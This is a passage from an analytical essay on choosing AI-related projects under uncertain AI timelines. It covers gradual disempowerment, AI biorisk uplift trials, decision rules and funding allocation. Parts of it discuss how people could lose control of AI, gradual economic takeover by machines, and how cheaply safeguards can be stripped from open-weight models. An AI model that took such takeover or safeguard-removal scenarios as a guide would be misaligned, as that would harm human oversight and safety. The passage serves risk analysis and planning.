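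Critch replied that he had counted the risks separately. If people lose control of AI and it then builds a machine economy that kills them, he counts those deaths in the 35%. The 50% covers only cases in which people never lost control of AI. He agreed that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the most likely cause, but his slow scenario extends to 2050.

This shows that he hadn't counted the same deaths twice, but it doesn't explain why the slow process would usually finish before somebody used a weapon. He lists armed conflict among the ways it could end, so some of the 50% may be fairly sudden deaths after years of decline. A strong health industry might prevent some of that decline. It would do much less against an engineered pathogen, where the detection system would be more useful.

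Other readers disagreed about how easily people could prevent an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. One thought it would be fairly easy if people were frightened enough, and believed Critch had once thought so too. Another replied that the leaders of all the major AI companies were excited about an intelligence explosion and trying to cause one. METR's finding that AI has sharply accelerated research at Anthropic supports the second view. This acceleration also leaves human industries less time to become rich and influential before AI can do without them.

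### Protection without power

The same reader who asked about faster extinction also asked how people would hold on to regulatory capture once they had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that people almost by definition have to keep some power over machines to avoid extinction. He chose healthcare because people, as its consumers, still have the final say in it, and he wants to preserve that. He put the chance of success at about 15%, the same as his estimate for humanity's survival.

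This answer makes the plan partly circular. Patients influence the health industry because they or somebody else pays for their treatment, and much of that money comes from wages, directly or through taxes and insurance. If AI replaces most workers, health companies may lose that money just when patients need political protection. Patients would need another source of income, such as shares in AI companies or payments from the state, before a health industry could do much to defend them.

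People can keep a claim on resources without working. Pensioners do so today, because the law protects their pensions and they can vote. Laws passed before 2030 might also outlast the economic conditions that produced them. But pensioners have the sympathy of workers who expect to retire themselves, and people in an economy run by machines would not have that protection.

Another reader doubted that industries that serve people could ever keep up, because machines can multiply much faster than people. To see how much this matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that industries that serve machines start at 5% of the economy and industries that serve people make up the other 95%.

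| Yearly growth of machine industries | Yearly growth of human industries | Years until they are equally large |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | About 13 |
| 30% | 6% | About 14 |
| 10% | 3% | About 45 |

Doubling the growth rate of human industries delays by less than two years the moment when machine industries overtake them, while holding machine industries to 10% growth delays it by more than 30 years. Better health companies therefore can't keep human industries ahead by growing. They would have to use their influence to change the rules while human industries were still the larger part of the economy.

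As one reader explained, a hospital run entirely by AI would still be part of the human economy because its patients are people. It would also need land and electricity, and the owner of a data centre might outbid it for both.

It is also uncertain which rules the health industry would ask for. Health companies profit from new treatments, so Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade gives them a reason to want more powerful AI sooner. Critch hopes that the benefits of present models will make people more willing to wait for it. That may be true of patients whom those models can help, but a patient with an incurable disease could easily become less willing to wait, and a company that hopes to sell her a cure might support her.

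### Helping people to see the problem

Most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. One reader therefore thought the main obstacle would be getting them to agree that extinction was approaching and to agree on what to do about it. AI tools for judgement could help with both. The reader usually worries that such tools will come too late to be useful, but a decline lasting many years would leave plenty of time to use them.

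This is a strong alternative to Critch's remedy because it doesn't require any industry to keep its power against machines. It also fits the slow scenario particularly well. A gradual takeover would show up in wages, tax revenues and the share of decisions that people still make, and people would have time to study these trends, which they wouldn't in a sudden one.

Critch had already given a possible reply in his post, writing that direct experience of a product convinces most people better than argument does. Officials have also often ignored good forecasts, and a correct warning about the economy of 2040 would be easy to ignore in 2030. But getting good medical advice from AI teaches a person nothing about whether the economy will keep serving her, and might even reassure her.

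### One company in a very large industry

Healthcare is already one of the world's largest industries, with sales of trillions of dollars a year. A start-up with $100 million in sales would add less than 0.01% to that total. Large companies and investors are also building medical AI, so much of what HealthcareAgents does for patients might happen without it.

Critch complained that effective altruists neglect business solutions. One of his readers wondered whether this work only looked neglected, since so many other people were already doing it. They could both be right, because health companies are common but few founders start one to influence how the economy treats people after AGI. If so, the neglected part of Critch's plan is the political work, and someone persuaded by him might do more good by organising existing hospitals, insurers and patient groups than by starting another company.

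Critch doesn't expect one company to be enough. He wants many ambitious people to found businesses that grow by helping others, and says he would be content if only some of his hopes for healthcare came true. ChatGPT is his best example of a single product that changed politics, but it did so by reaching an enormous number of people, and nothing suggests that HealthcareAgents has reached nearly as many.

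Other readers thought the whole argument was too abstract. One would bet that working through the plan in detail would quickly reveal a flaw, and distrusted any plan based on the balance between whole industries. Another didn't believe the theory of change when the post came out or later, and doubted that it had led anyone to take up this work for the right reasons.

One reader made the more concrete suggestion that governments could extend the laws that reserve certain tasks for qualified doctors, lawyers and auditors, so that people stay in control even when AI does most of the thinking. Medicine is a natural place to start because it already has many of these rules, and doctors would defend them. The reader admitted that this would slow economic growth. It could also deny care to the patients who need it most. Requiring a doctor to approve an AI's prescriptions is a modest safeguard in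 Stockholm, but in sub-Saharan Africa, where doctors are scarce, it could leave many patients without a prescription.

### Gradual disempowerment

The wider danger is usually called gradual disempowerment, after the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. Like Critch, they expect the economy to serve people less as AI takes over human work. They think the same could happen to the state and to culture, and that voting and consumer choice may not be enough to prevent it.

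When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others too. A company that has grown rich by replacing its staff with AI can lobby for laws that make replacement easier, and a public that gets its news and companionship from AI may not object. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence.

Their account supports much of Critch's diagnosis, including his warning that people could keep control of each AI system and still lose control of the economy. But the account doesn't depend on successionists. A manager who would hate to see humanity disappear may still replace her staff with AI, because her company will go bankrupt if her competitors do this and she doesn't. The danger therefore remains even if Critch has greatly overestimated how many people would accept extinction.

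This is a problem for Critch's remedy, because health companies face the same pressure as that manager, and one that refused to automate could lose its patients to a cheaper rival. Critch also recommends social events that celebrate humanity, but these wouldn't relieve the pressure on the manager.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence AI has gained, limiting or taxing it where necessary, and strengthening the ways people can steer their institutions. They also call for research on how to keep whole societies, not just single AI systems, aligned with human interests. Critch's support for rules that require human involvement fits well with these proposals. Their point that economic power shapes laws also supports his case for a bigger health industry, but only indirectly. Neither he nor they give an example of an industry that has protected people in this way, and both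 arguments remain largely theoretical.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare the danger to what often happens in countries that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil has less need of healthy, educated taxpayers, so it has less reason to pay for hospitals and schools. If AI provides the money instead, many more governments could end up in this position. This supports Critch's fear that healthcare could shrink in the 2030s. But health companies that sell mainly to governments could also lose their biggest customer just when Critch needs them to be strong.

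Drago and Laine want people to build AI that makes workers more capable instead of replacing them, and to spread control of the technology widely. Founders can help, but starting a company that serves human needs isn't enough. A hospital chain that replaces all its staff with AI and sends the profits to a few owners still serves patients, but it leaves most people with less power.

The team of six could build a clinic tool that advises a clinical officer like Njeri in Nairobi and leaves the decision to her, which would make her better at her job and harder to replace. Or it could build one that examines patients and prescribes by itself, so that a clinic could operate without her. If the team wants to keep people economically important, it should build the first, but the second might save more lives in a district with no clinical officers to hire.

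## How catastrophic outcomes change the ranking

So far, the comparison of the three projects has counted only their possible benefits. A project can also make a catastrophe more likely, by speeding up AI in general or by giving someone a better way to do harm. Two teams that agree on all the facts may still choose different projects because one minds a bad outcome more than the other.

### Speeding up AI by accident

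Capability spillover can happen through investment. When a clinic pays for the team's tool, some of that money goes to the AI company whose model the tool uses, and the tool's success may persuade investors to put more money into AI. The team may also discover a method that AI companies can reuse, such as a way to keep a model reliable through thousands of pages of records. Hiring tends to have the opposite effect, because engineers who build hospital software aren't spending that time making models more capable.

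Forethought argues in its appendices on AI tools that how much an application changes the arrival date of transformative AI depends on the application. An automated negotiator is far from core AI research, so it could affect the date only through investment and hiring, and the net effect is likely very small. Tools that automate research could matter more, because learning to automate one field may help people automate others. Developers also use some applications as foundations for the next generation of AI.

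By this reasoning, the drug programme needs the closest look. AI companies learn little from a model that only scores molecules, but a system that plans experiments, reads the results and decides what to try next could be as useful for AI research as for drug research.

Forethought's test for such a project is to compare the benefit of having the application earlier with the harm of having less time to prepare for transformative AI. People disagree about how bad it is to lose that time, but on almost any view some applications will pass. The answer can also change over time, because going without a good application becomes worse as AI applications drive more of what matters in the world.

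The numbers in this example of the test are invented, except for the price per patient. Suppose the clinic team pays $100,000 a year for its model. At the $0.04 per patient that Penda paid, this covers 2.5 million patients. Suppose the AI industry earns $100 billion a year, and that doubling its income would bring transformative AI forward by a year. The team's fees are a millionth of that income, so they bring transformative AI forward by about 32 seconds. If each month of preparation cuts the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points, losing 32 seconds of preparation leads to about 100 more deaths in expectation. The tool would have to prevent one death per 25,000 patients to offset these.

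The tool might well prevent enough deaths to offset the harm in this example. The best estimate from Penda's trial was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, or 125 per 25,000, and only one of those 125 would have to be a prevented death. The trial's range also included no benefit. The example probably exaggerates the harm, because much of the fee pays for running the model and because faster progress would also bring cures forward. At 150,000 deaths a day, getting cures 32 seconds earlier could save up to 55 people.

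A reusable technique would be a much bigger worry than the fees. On the same assumptions, publishing a technique that saved AI companies one day would cause about 260,000 deaths in expectation, before subtracting any benefit from earlier cures. A team that finds such a technique can often use it without publishing it, although secrecy achieves little if others are about to find it too.

### What AI adds to biological risk

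Medical and biological AI can also help people who want to do harm. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the knowledge needed to make a vaccine can also help people make a weapon. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 can identify disease-causing mutations, but according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it and its predecessor also helped researchers design 16 working viruses that kill bacteria. Such viruses could be useful in medicine, but the work also shows that AI can help design a complete virus.

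Biological attacks have been rare, and informed people disagree about how much AI changes that. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should start by asking why there is so little terrorism. Most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the skills and resources to make a biological weapon. Amodei worries that AI could supply those skills. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he and his colleagues expected a serious incident within a year, either a disruption of a commercial system or a real attack.

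The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off.

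Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people with AI did slightly better on most individual tasks and usually got further before failing. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

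The trial suggests that those models are unlikely to have a very large effect on novices, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Experts had predicted that 12% of participants without AI and 27% of those with it would finish, but so few did in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also didn't test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do.

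AI helped much more in a study that involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. However, the study had only 57 participants, and solving a problem on paper is much easier than carrying out the solution.

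The two studies' results may differ because laboratory work depends on practical skills that people can't easily learn from text. But a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models in the laboratory trial often gave incorrect advice. That makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because developers can correct bad advice more easily than AI can teach practical skills.

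No public trial seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026, so the evidence about them comes mostly from their developers. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could not say with confidence whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it assumed the model would. It concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. It called the risk of catastrophe from known weapons, with its protections in place, "low, but still not negligible".

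The biologists who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saved an expert meaningful time. They found that it rarely had new ideas and sometimes presented guesses as facts, and that people without expertise were less likely to catch its mistakes. This fits the novice trial. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the panels were small enough for one person's opinion to matter. Two of the three chemistry experts whose scores Anthropic describes found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0.

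### Safeguards a project can adopt

The risk from a particular project depends on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. The clinic tool adds almost nothing if it only gives doctors advice they could get from any general model. The detection system could add more, because its software contains information about dangerous organisms. The drug programme could add the most if the team trains and releases a new model for designing biological molecules.

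Whether a model is hosted or open-weight also affects the risk. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer can no longer enforce any controls once it is released. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra described tests in which her team found several open-weight models quite comparable to the best hosted ones and could remove their safeguards easily and cheaply. Getting information from a model is still only one small step towards an attack.

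A hosted model lets the provider watch for misuse and block it, but the clinic tool may need to run in places without reliable internet. A reasonable compromise would be to give those clinics a small model with only the medical knowledge they need. For the drug programme, the team could keep its model on its own servers and give access only to researchers whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have such trusted-access programmes for their advanced capabilities.

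No single safeguard is enough, according to RAND (2026), which proposes nine that work together. They include restricting access to dangerous information and tools, screening orders for biological materials, monitoring how people use AI, and responding quickly to outbreaks. Cutting off information or materials may be enough to stop a lone attacker. A state or a rich group can get around such barriers, so the aim in those cases is to make an attack more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

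A small team can help with several of these layers. It can keep records of unusual requests and agree in advance whom to tell about them, since a request that looks harmless to one company may form a pattern with requests to others. It can ask outside specialists to test a model before release. The detection team could also share its alarms freely without revealing which organisms its system tends to miss.

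Safeguards also keep out some legitimate users. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens will also block some vaccine researchers, and a small hospital may fail a background check designed for universities. The team should count the benefit lost by turning these users away when it decides how strict to be.

### Three ways to read one table

Suppose the team has now allowed for these harms and has to choose a project. The table gives invented payoffs for transformative AI arriving early (by the beginning of 2033) or late. The clinic tool does most of its good in its first few years, so the arrival date doesn't change its payoff. The detection system is worth more if AI arrives early, when the danger is greater and few other defences exist. The drug isn't ready in time if AI arrives early.

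| Project | AI arrives early | AI arrives late | Expected value with a 30% chance of early arrival | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic tool | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** | 10 |
| Pathogen detection | 16 | 4 | 7.6 | 4 | **8** |
| Drug programme | 0 | 12 | **8.4** | 0 | 16 |

*Expected value is* the average payoff, weighted by the chance of each case. For the detection system it is 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 4 = 7.6. *Regret* is how much less a project achieves than the best project would have achieved in the same case. If AI arrives late, for example, the detection system achieves 4 and the drug would have achieved 12, so the detection system's regret is 8.

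A team that maximises expected value therefore builds the drug programme, one that wants the best worst case builds the clinic tool, and one that wants the least regret builds the detection system.

**Expected value** is the only one of the three methods that uses everything the team knows about the chances. Over many decisions, it also tends to produce the most good in total. This suits a funder with hundreds of grants, but a team that chooses only once also has a reason to use it. A founder may sensibly refuse to gamble her savings, because losing them would hurt her more than doubling them would help. That reasoning doesn't apply to lives, because the tenth patient a project saves matters as much as the first.

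The method's weakness is that its answer can depend on a probability that nobody knows well. The drug programme and the detection system have equal expected value when the chance of early arrival is one in three, and above that the detection system is better. Ord's curve gives just under 30% for arrival by the beginning of 2033, so the team would choose the drug programme on that forecast. Kokotajlo's March curve gives 63%, which would lead them to choose the detection system. The clinic tool doesn't have the highest expected value at any probability.

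Choosing the option with **the best worst case** requires no probabilities, and it makes sense if the team can't tolerate a bad result. A company that would go bankrupt without an early success has a good reason to build the clinic tool. The method also suits defence against an intelligent attacker, who will look for the weakest point. But no opponent chooses AI's arrival date, and the method ignores everything except the worst outcome, so it would still favour the clinic tool if the drug were worth 12,000 in the late case.

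Comparing worst cases also becomes useless once the team counts very unlikely harms. Almost any project could conceivably contribute to a disaster, including the clinic tool through its model fees. If every project's worst case is the end of the world, the comparison can't distinguish between them.

**The smallest maximum regret** also needs no probabilities, but it is less pessimistic because it accounts for missed opportunities. In the table it leads to the detection system, a sensible compromise because it is the best project if AI arrives early and still does some good if AI arrives late.

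Ord's objection to letting the fear of wasted work guide such choices also applies to the formal method of minimising the largest regret, because that method ignores how likely each regret is. If the chance of early arrival were only 1%, someone using it would still build the detection system, even though its expected value would be 4.1 and the drug programme's would be 11.9. His objection is mainly about a feeling, however, whereas the formal method compares payoffs and also counts the regret of missing a good slow project.

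Adding an option that the team doesn't take can also change its choice. Suppose the team hears of a second drug programme, worth 0 if AI arrives early and 15 if it arrives late. The detection system's largest regret rises from 8 to 11, while the clinic tool's stays at 10. The team should now switch to the clinic tool, although neither project has changed.

### When the probabilities are in doubt

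Researchers use the term *deep uncertainty* for situations in which people can't agree on the probabilities or on a model of how the world works. In one common approach, *robust decision making*, analysts test a plan against many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and look for ways to improve it. They want a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

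The team could do a simple version of this by using both forecasts. On Ord's curve, the drug programme has the highest expected value, about 1.3 above the detection system's. On Kokotajlo's, the detection system has the highest, about 7.1 above the drug programme's. A team that can't decide which forecaster to believe therefore has a good reason to build the detection system. This argument is better than one based on regret alone because it ignores probabilities that neither forecaster holds. If the team allowed every probability from 0 to 100%, it would be back to minimising the largest regret.

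Testing the payoffs can be just as useful. Suppose health authorities often ignored the detection system's alarms, reducing its payoff in the early case from 16 to 8. With a 30% chance of early arrival, its expected value would fall to 5.2, below the clinic tool's. The clinic tool would also have the smallest maximum regret. The team might learn more from a few meetings with health officials than from another month of reading forecasts.

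Under the November forecasts, transformative AI may well arrive before 2028, so much of the chance of early arrival falls before the detection system starts in 2029. The payoff of 16 then looks too high, because it has to be an average over all early dates, including those before the system starts. With a 65% chance of early arrival, the detection system remains better than the clinic tool only if that average is above about 7.

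RAND's plan for biological defence applies the same approach to policy. Nobody knows how fast AI will improve at biology or who will try to misuse it first, so the plan is "designed to be robust across a range of future possibilities", says Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind it. Because some safeguards will take years to build, RAND recommends starting before the danger is undeniable.

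Robust planning still depends on judgement, because analysts have to decide which futures to include. If they leave out a future in which AI stalls for thirty years, they will undervalue slow research. But if they include every imaginable future, no plan will do well in all of them.

### Limits on added risk

Some people set a hard limit on how much catastrophic risk a project may add and reject any project that exceeds it, however good its other effects are.

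Expected-value calculations can be very unstable when they include a small chance of catastrophe. Suppose the detection team's model might leak and help an attacker cause a loss of 10,000 on the table's scale. If the chance of this is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 0.1, and the ranking hardly changes. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 10, which is more than the system's expected benefit. Nobody has enough experience of such leaks to say which probability is closer to the truth, and the people who want to build the system are likely to prefer the lower one.

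A limit is easiest to defend when the harm would be permanent and would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. Ord points out that even a 1% chance of extinction from superintelligence amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, and he thinks people who want to impose such a risk on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence. Limits also help when many groups make the same choice separately. If 1,000 teams each accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one team causes one is almost 10%.

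A limit of zero added risk would stop all useful work, since no team can prove that its project meets it. It can also be a mistake to count only the risk that a project adds, because a detection system that adds 0.001 percentage points of risk and removes 0.1 makes people safer. But if every team could subtract its own estimate of the risk it removes, decisions would again depend on the unreliable calculation. A workable compromise is to require a clear overall reduction in risk and to forbid certain actions, such as releasing a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, whatever their estimated benefit.

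Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are limits that don't require a probability estimate. They describe what a model can do, and the company adds protections when it thinks a model may have reached a threshold. For Mythos 5.1, it also restricted access to some research biology, although it had concluded the model was below the higher threshold. A small team can write similar conditions for its own project before starting, when it has less to lose by keeping to them.

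### Very small chances of very large losses

Expected value gives strange results when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous number. Suppose somebody claims that a project will lower the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion. If ten quadrillion people might otherwise live in the future, the project would save 10,000 lives in expectation, which could be more than the clinic tool will ever save. Anyone can make a speculative project outrank a real one by assuming a larger future population. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*.

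One response is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. This works for a single strange claim, but it would let someone divide one serious risk into a million small ones and ignore them all. The cut-off would also be arbitrary, because there is no obvious reason to care about a one-in-a-million chance but not a one-in-two-million chance.

A better response is to ask what evidence supports the claimed one-in-a-trillion reduction in extinction risk. Nobody can measure a change that small, and the project might just as easily raise the risk by the same amount. Because the team has no reason to think either more likely, the two possibilities roughly cancel, and it can go back to comparing the effects it knows something about. Larger stakes don't change this, because they increase the possible benefit and the possible harm equally.

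The clinic tool's 32 seconds differ from the one-in-a-trillion claim because they are a small share of an effect that people can study as a whole. If 10,000 teams each paid AI companies $100,000 a year, the industry would earn another $1 billion, and on the earlier assumptions transformative AI would arrive three or four days sooner. Economists can investigate how much faster AI improves when its developers earn more. Even if 10,000 teams each ran the project with the one-in-a-trillion claim, the total claimed change would be only one in a hundred million, and there would still be no way to check it.

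## Dividing effort among projects

One person usually does more good by specialising. It takes years to learn how hospitals buy software or how to sequence sewage, and somebody who splits her time equally among three projects may never get good at any of them.

A large funder has more reason to spread its effort, because each extra dollar spent on the same kind of project tends to achieve less than the one before. Its first grants for pathogen detection would go to the best teams in the cities with the busiest airports, but the thirtieth might go to a weak team in a city already covered by sewage sampling in neighbouring cities.

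People in a community also have different skills. Suppose a virologist could do 10 units of good in a year on the detection system or 2 on the clinic tool, while a hospital software engineer could do 3 on the detection system or 6 on the clinic tool. Together they do 13 units of good if both join the detection system because it ranks first overall, but 16 if each joins the project where they can do more good.

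Projects can also fail together. Suppose a funder backs ten detection projects, each with a 30% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If they all succeed or all fail depending on whether the same health agency responds to their alarms, the chance is only 30%. The expected number of successes is three in both cases, so shared failure matters most to a funder who needs one working system and would gain little from a second. It matters much less to a charity that hands out bednets, because the last net does as much good as the first.

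### The allocation rule

How far to spread money depends on how quickly returns fall. Suppose a funder wants to influence four periods, which have weights *w*₁ to *w*₄, and spends *x*₁ to *x*₄ on them. If returns are *logarithmic*, every doubling of spending on a period adds the same amount of good, and the total is

*w*₁ ln *x*₁ + *w*₂ ln *x*₂ + *w*₃ ln *x*₃ + *w*₄ ln *x*₄

An extra dollar for a period then adds *w*/*x*. If *w*/*x* is higher for one period than for another, the funder can do better by moving money to the period where it is higher. The best split makes *w*/*x* equal for all periods, which happens when each period's share of the budget equals its share of the weight.

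If a funder with $100 million followed Levin's weights for when people will make the most important decisions, it would spend $44 million on influencing the period before 2029, $24 million on 2029–2032, $19 million on 2033–2036 and $13 million on later years. The funder may have to pay out the money before the period it is meant to affect. For example, a sampling network meant to work from 2029 needs money now.

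If returns are *linear*, the thirtieth grant does as much good as the first, so the whole budget should go to the period with the highest weight. The table also shows two other cases.

| How returns change | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: twice the money does twice the good | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Square root: four times the money does twice the good | 64% | 19% | 12% | 6% |
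| Logarithmic: each doubling adds the same amount | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| Steeper: each doubling halves the good still left to do | 34% | 25% | 22% | 18% |

Under logarithmic returns, moderate mistakes in the weights do limited harm. If Levin's weights are right but the funder splits the money evenly, it does as much good as it would by splitting about 90% of the budget perfectly. If it uses Greenblatt's original percentages, without Levin's adjustment for leverage, it does as much good as it would by splitting about 75% of the budget perfectly. A funder can therefore start before it has settled the argument about leverage. Under linear returns, however, a small error in the weights can send all the money to the wrong project.

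A small donor should consider what others already fund. Suppose a community spends $100 million, with $60 million on the period before 2029 and $5 million on the years after 2036. Under Levin's weights, an extra dollar then does 44/60, or about 0.7, units of good in the early period and 13/5, or 2.6, in the late one. A donor with $100,000 who accepts those weights should give all of it to the late period, even though that period has the lowest weight, because her gift is too small to change the returns and they are practically linear for her.

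### Which projects fit which assumption

Bednets probably have nearly linear returns until the charity runs out of places that need them. Spending on model fees for the clinic tool has similar returns, since another $40,000 pays for another million patients. Returns in research fields look more logarithmic, because the first few groups can take the most promising ideas and later groups have to work on what is left.

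Trials and sampling networks fit neither assumption at low levels of funding. Half the money for a drug trial may produce no usable answer, and two sampling sites may miss an outbreak that twelve would catch. Such projects should get either enough money to reach a useful size or none. The logarithmic formula doesn't suit them because it treats the first dollar as enormously valuable. A funder with $1 million who followed it would set aside $130,000 for the years after 2036, which might not pay for even one researcher for long enough to finish anything. The funder would do better to fund one project properly and leave the other periods to somebody else.

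One organisation can face several kinds of returns at once. SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, has a laboratory that can process more than 80 samples a week. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* explains that the laboratory had been running well below that because of the cost of sequencing supplies. Until the laboratory is full, more money pays for more samples at a fairly steady rate. After that, the next sample requires new equipment and staff.

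Levin's weights don't apply to work that only treats patients. A foundation that funds both medicine and preparation for AI could therefore set two budgets and divide each one separately.

### Hedging against early arrival or betting on it

Ord uses *hedging* against early arrival to mean giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. In his Forethought essay, he strongly recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge more. But he thinks professionals who already work on AI risk are hedging heavily, and may even have started *betting* on early arrival. He isn't sure, because it's hard to see everything the community is doing.

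The allocation rule can be used to estimate roughly when a community has stopped hedging and started betting on one case. Ord's curve gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years. With logarithmic returns, that implies putting a third of all effort into that case if a given effort does twice as much good there as in the alternative. Putting in 90% would be justified only if effort did 36 times as much good. On Kokotajlo's March curve, which gives about a 47% chance over the same period, 10 times would be enough. The largest ratio between any two of Levin's multipliers is 9, so a community that put 90% of its effort into arrival within five years would be betting if it accepted Ord's curve, and close to the limit of hedging if it accepted Kokotajlo's.

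Ord concludes that people working on transformative AI probably underrate projects that take five or more years to produce results, such as founding research fields, building organisations and training students. The benefits of these projects can compound. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and seventeen years later more than 10,000 people had joined. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

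These examples show that slow projects can have very large effects, but Ord picked them in hindsight because they succeeded, and he doesn't say how many similar projects failed. These projects also had plenty of time, whereas on Ord's curve a project that starts now and needs 17 years has less than an even chance of getting that long.

People who would concentrate on early dates can reply that AI safety is more neglected today, and Ord accepts that this sometimes matters more than the risk that a project finishes too late. Those who accept the November forecasts have a stronger argument, because if the forecasts are right, any project that takes five years would lose much of its value.

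A funder can also prepare for late arrival by saving money now. If transformative AI hasn't come by 2030, the funder can then pay for projects aimed at 2040, with better information about which to choose. Spending 80% of this year's money on projects aimed at early dates may be a reasonable hedge if the funder keeps enough for later. But a funder who waits until 2030 can't then buy four years of observations on patients or hire a researcher who has been training since 2026. Both sides could accept a portfolio that starts the slow projects for late arrival now and leaves the others for later.

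Projects meant for a late arrival of transformative AI should differ from the rest of the portfolio in more than pace. Ord expects that by 2035 different politicians will be in power, different companies may lead AI, and unemployment could be in double digits. He is therefore more open to approaches that wouldn't work today and less keen on ones that depend on today's leaders. He also wants people to avoid statements that would discredit them if transformative AI came late. For a long study of patients, this means storing records in a format that doesn't depend on one company's software, and not telling volunteers that AI will cure them by 2030.

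### Paying in stages

A funder can lose less money on projects that fail by paying for them in stages. Suppose a pilot of the clinic tool would cost $1 million and a full roll-out another $9 million, and there is a 30% chance that the tool works. A funder that commits the full $10 million to each of many such tools at the start will spend about $33 million for each one that works. If it pays for the roll-out only after a successful pilot, and pilots always show correctly whether a tool works, the expected cost per tool is $1 million + 0.3 × $9 million = $3.7 million, or about $12 million for each one that works.

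Real pilots sometimes give wrong results. If the pilot passes 80% of the tools that work and 20% of those that don't, 38% of all tools go on to the roll-out, made up of 24% that work and 14% that don't. The cost is then about $18 million per working tool, still much less than $33 million, but the pilot also rejects a fifth of the working tools.

Funding in stages also causes delays, which matter more when transformative AI may come soon. If the funder needs six months to review each pilot, clinics get the tool six months later, and the staff may have left by then. The funder can avoid much of this by agreeing on the test beforehand and paying the staff's wages during the review. Some projects aren't possible with short commitments. For example, an airport may refuse to redesign its plumbing for a sampling system funded for only one year.

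The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, are using staged funding in a $50 million programme for city services, including public health. According to Semana's *Rockefeller y OpenAI anuncian una alianza de US$50 millones* (2026), the programme will offer smaller grants to develop and test proposals and larger ones to expand tools that have already shown results. Grants range from $500,000 to $2 million and last 24 months. One project that inspired the programme is Dengue.AI in Cali, Colombia, which its organisers say can predict dengue outbreaks up to three weeks ahead. Before paying to expand such a tool, a funder could check whether it had led the city to send out mosquito-control teams earlier.

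The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million grant to SecureBio for detection has targets that a later funder could use in the same way. Within a year, SecureBio plans to cut the time from sample to usable result from 14 days to 3, extend its nasal swab programme to three more cities, and raise its weekly output to 80 billion pairs of genetic readings. If infections double every three and a half days, raising the alarm 11 days earlier would mean that about a ninth as many people are infected at that point.

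SecureBio expects most of the improvement in speed to come from better logistics and operations, which makes a one-year deadline reasonable. It also says that protecting a whole country would take far more money, and that this grant should give funders a clearer idea of what such a system would cost and deliver. If the delay is still ten days in late 2027, a funder would have good reason to find out why before paying for a national network.

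### Signals agreed in advance

People who have spent years on a project can nearly always find a reason to continue it. This is harder if they agreed beforehand which signals would change the plan. A useful signal is one an outsider can check, with a date for checking it and a response the team has already prepared. The table gives examples for the clinic tool, with invented thresholds.

| Signal | When to check | Agreed response |
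|---|---|---|
| Clinicians fully follow fewer than 40% of the most serious alerts | After 6 months | Redesign the alerts before adding clinics |
| A randomised comparison rules out a benefit of two fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients | After 18 months | Stop expanding, and publish the results |
| A general AI model matches the tool on a fixed set of 500 cases | Every 3 months | Stop developing the software, and move staff to training and patient follow-up |
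| Independent assessors find that an AI company has fully automated its research | Whenever it happens | Start no new work that takes over a year, and store patient records so that later AI can use them |
| Transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2029 | January 2030 | Spend the reserve on following patients for longer |

Penda's clinicians fell well short of the 40% threshold, so a team there would already be redesigning the alerts.

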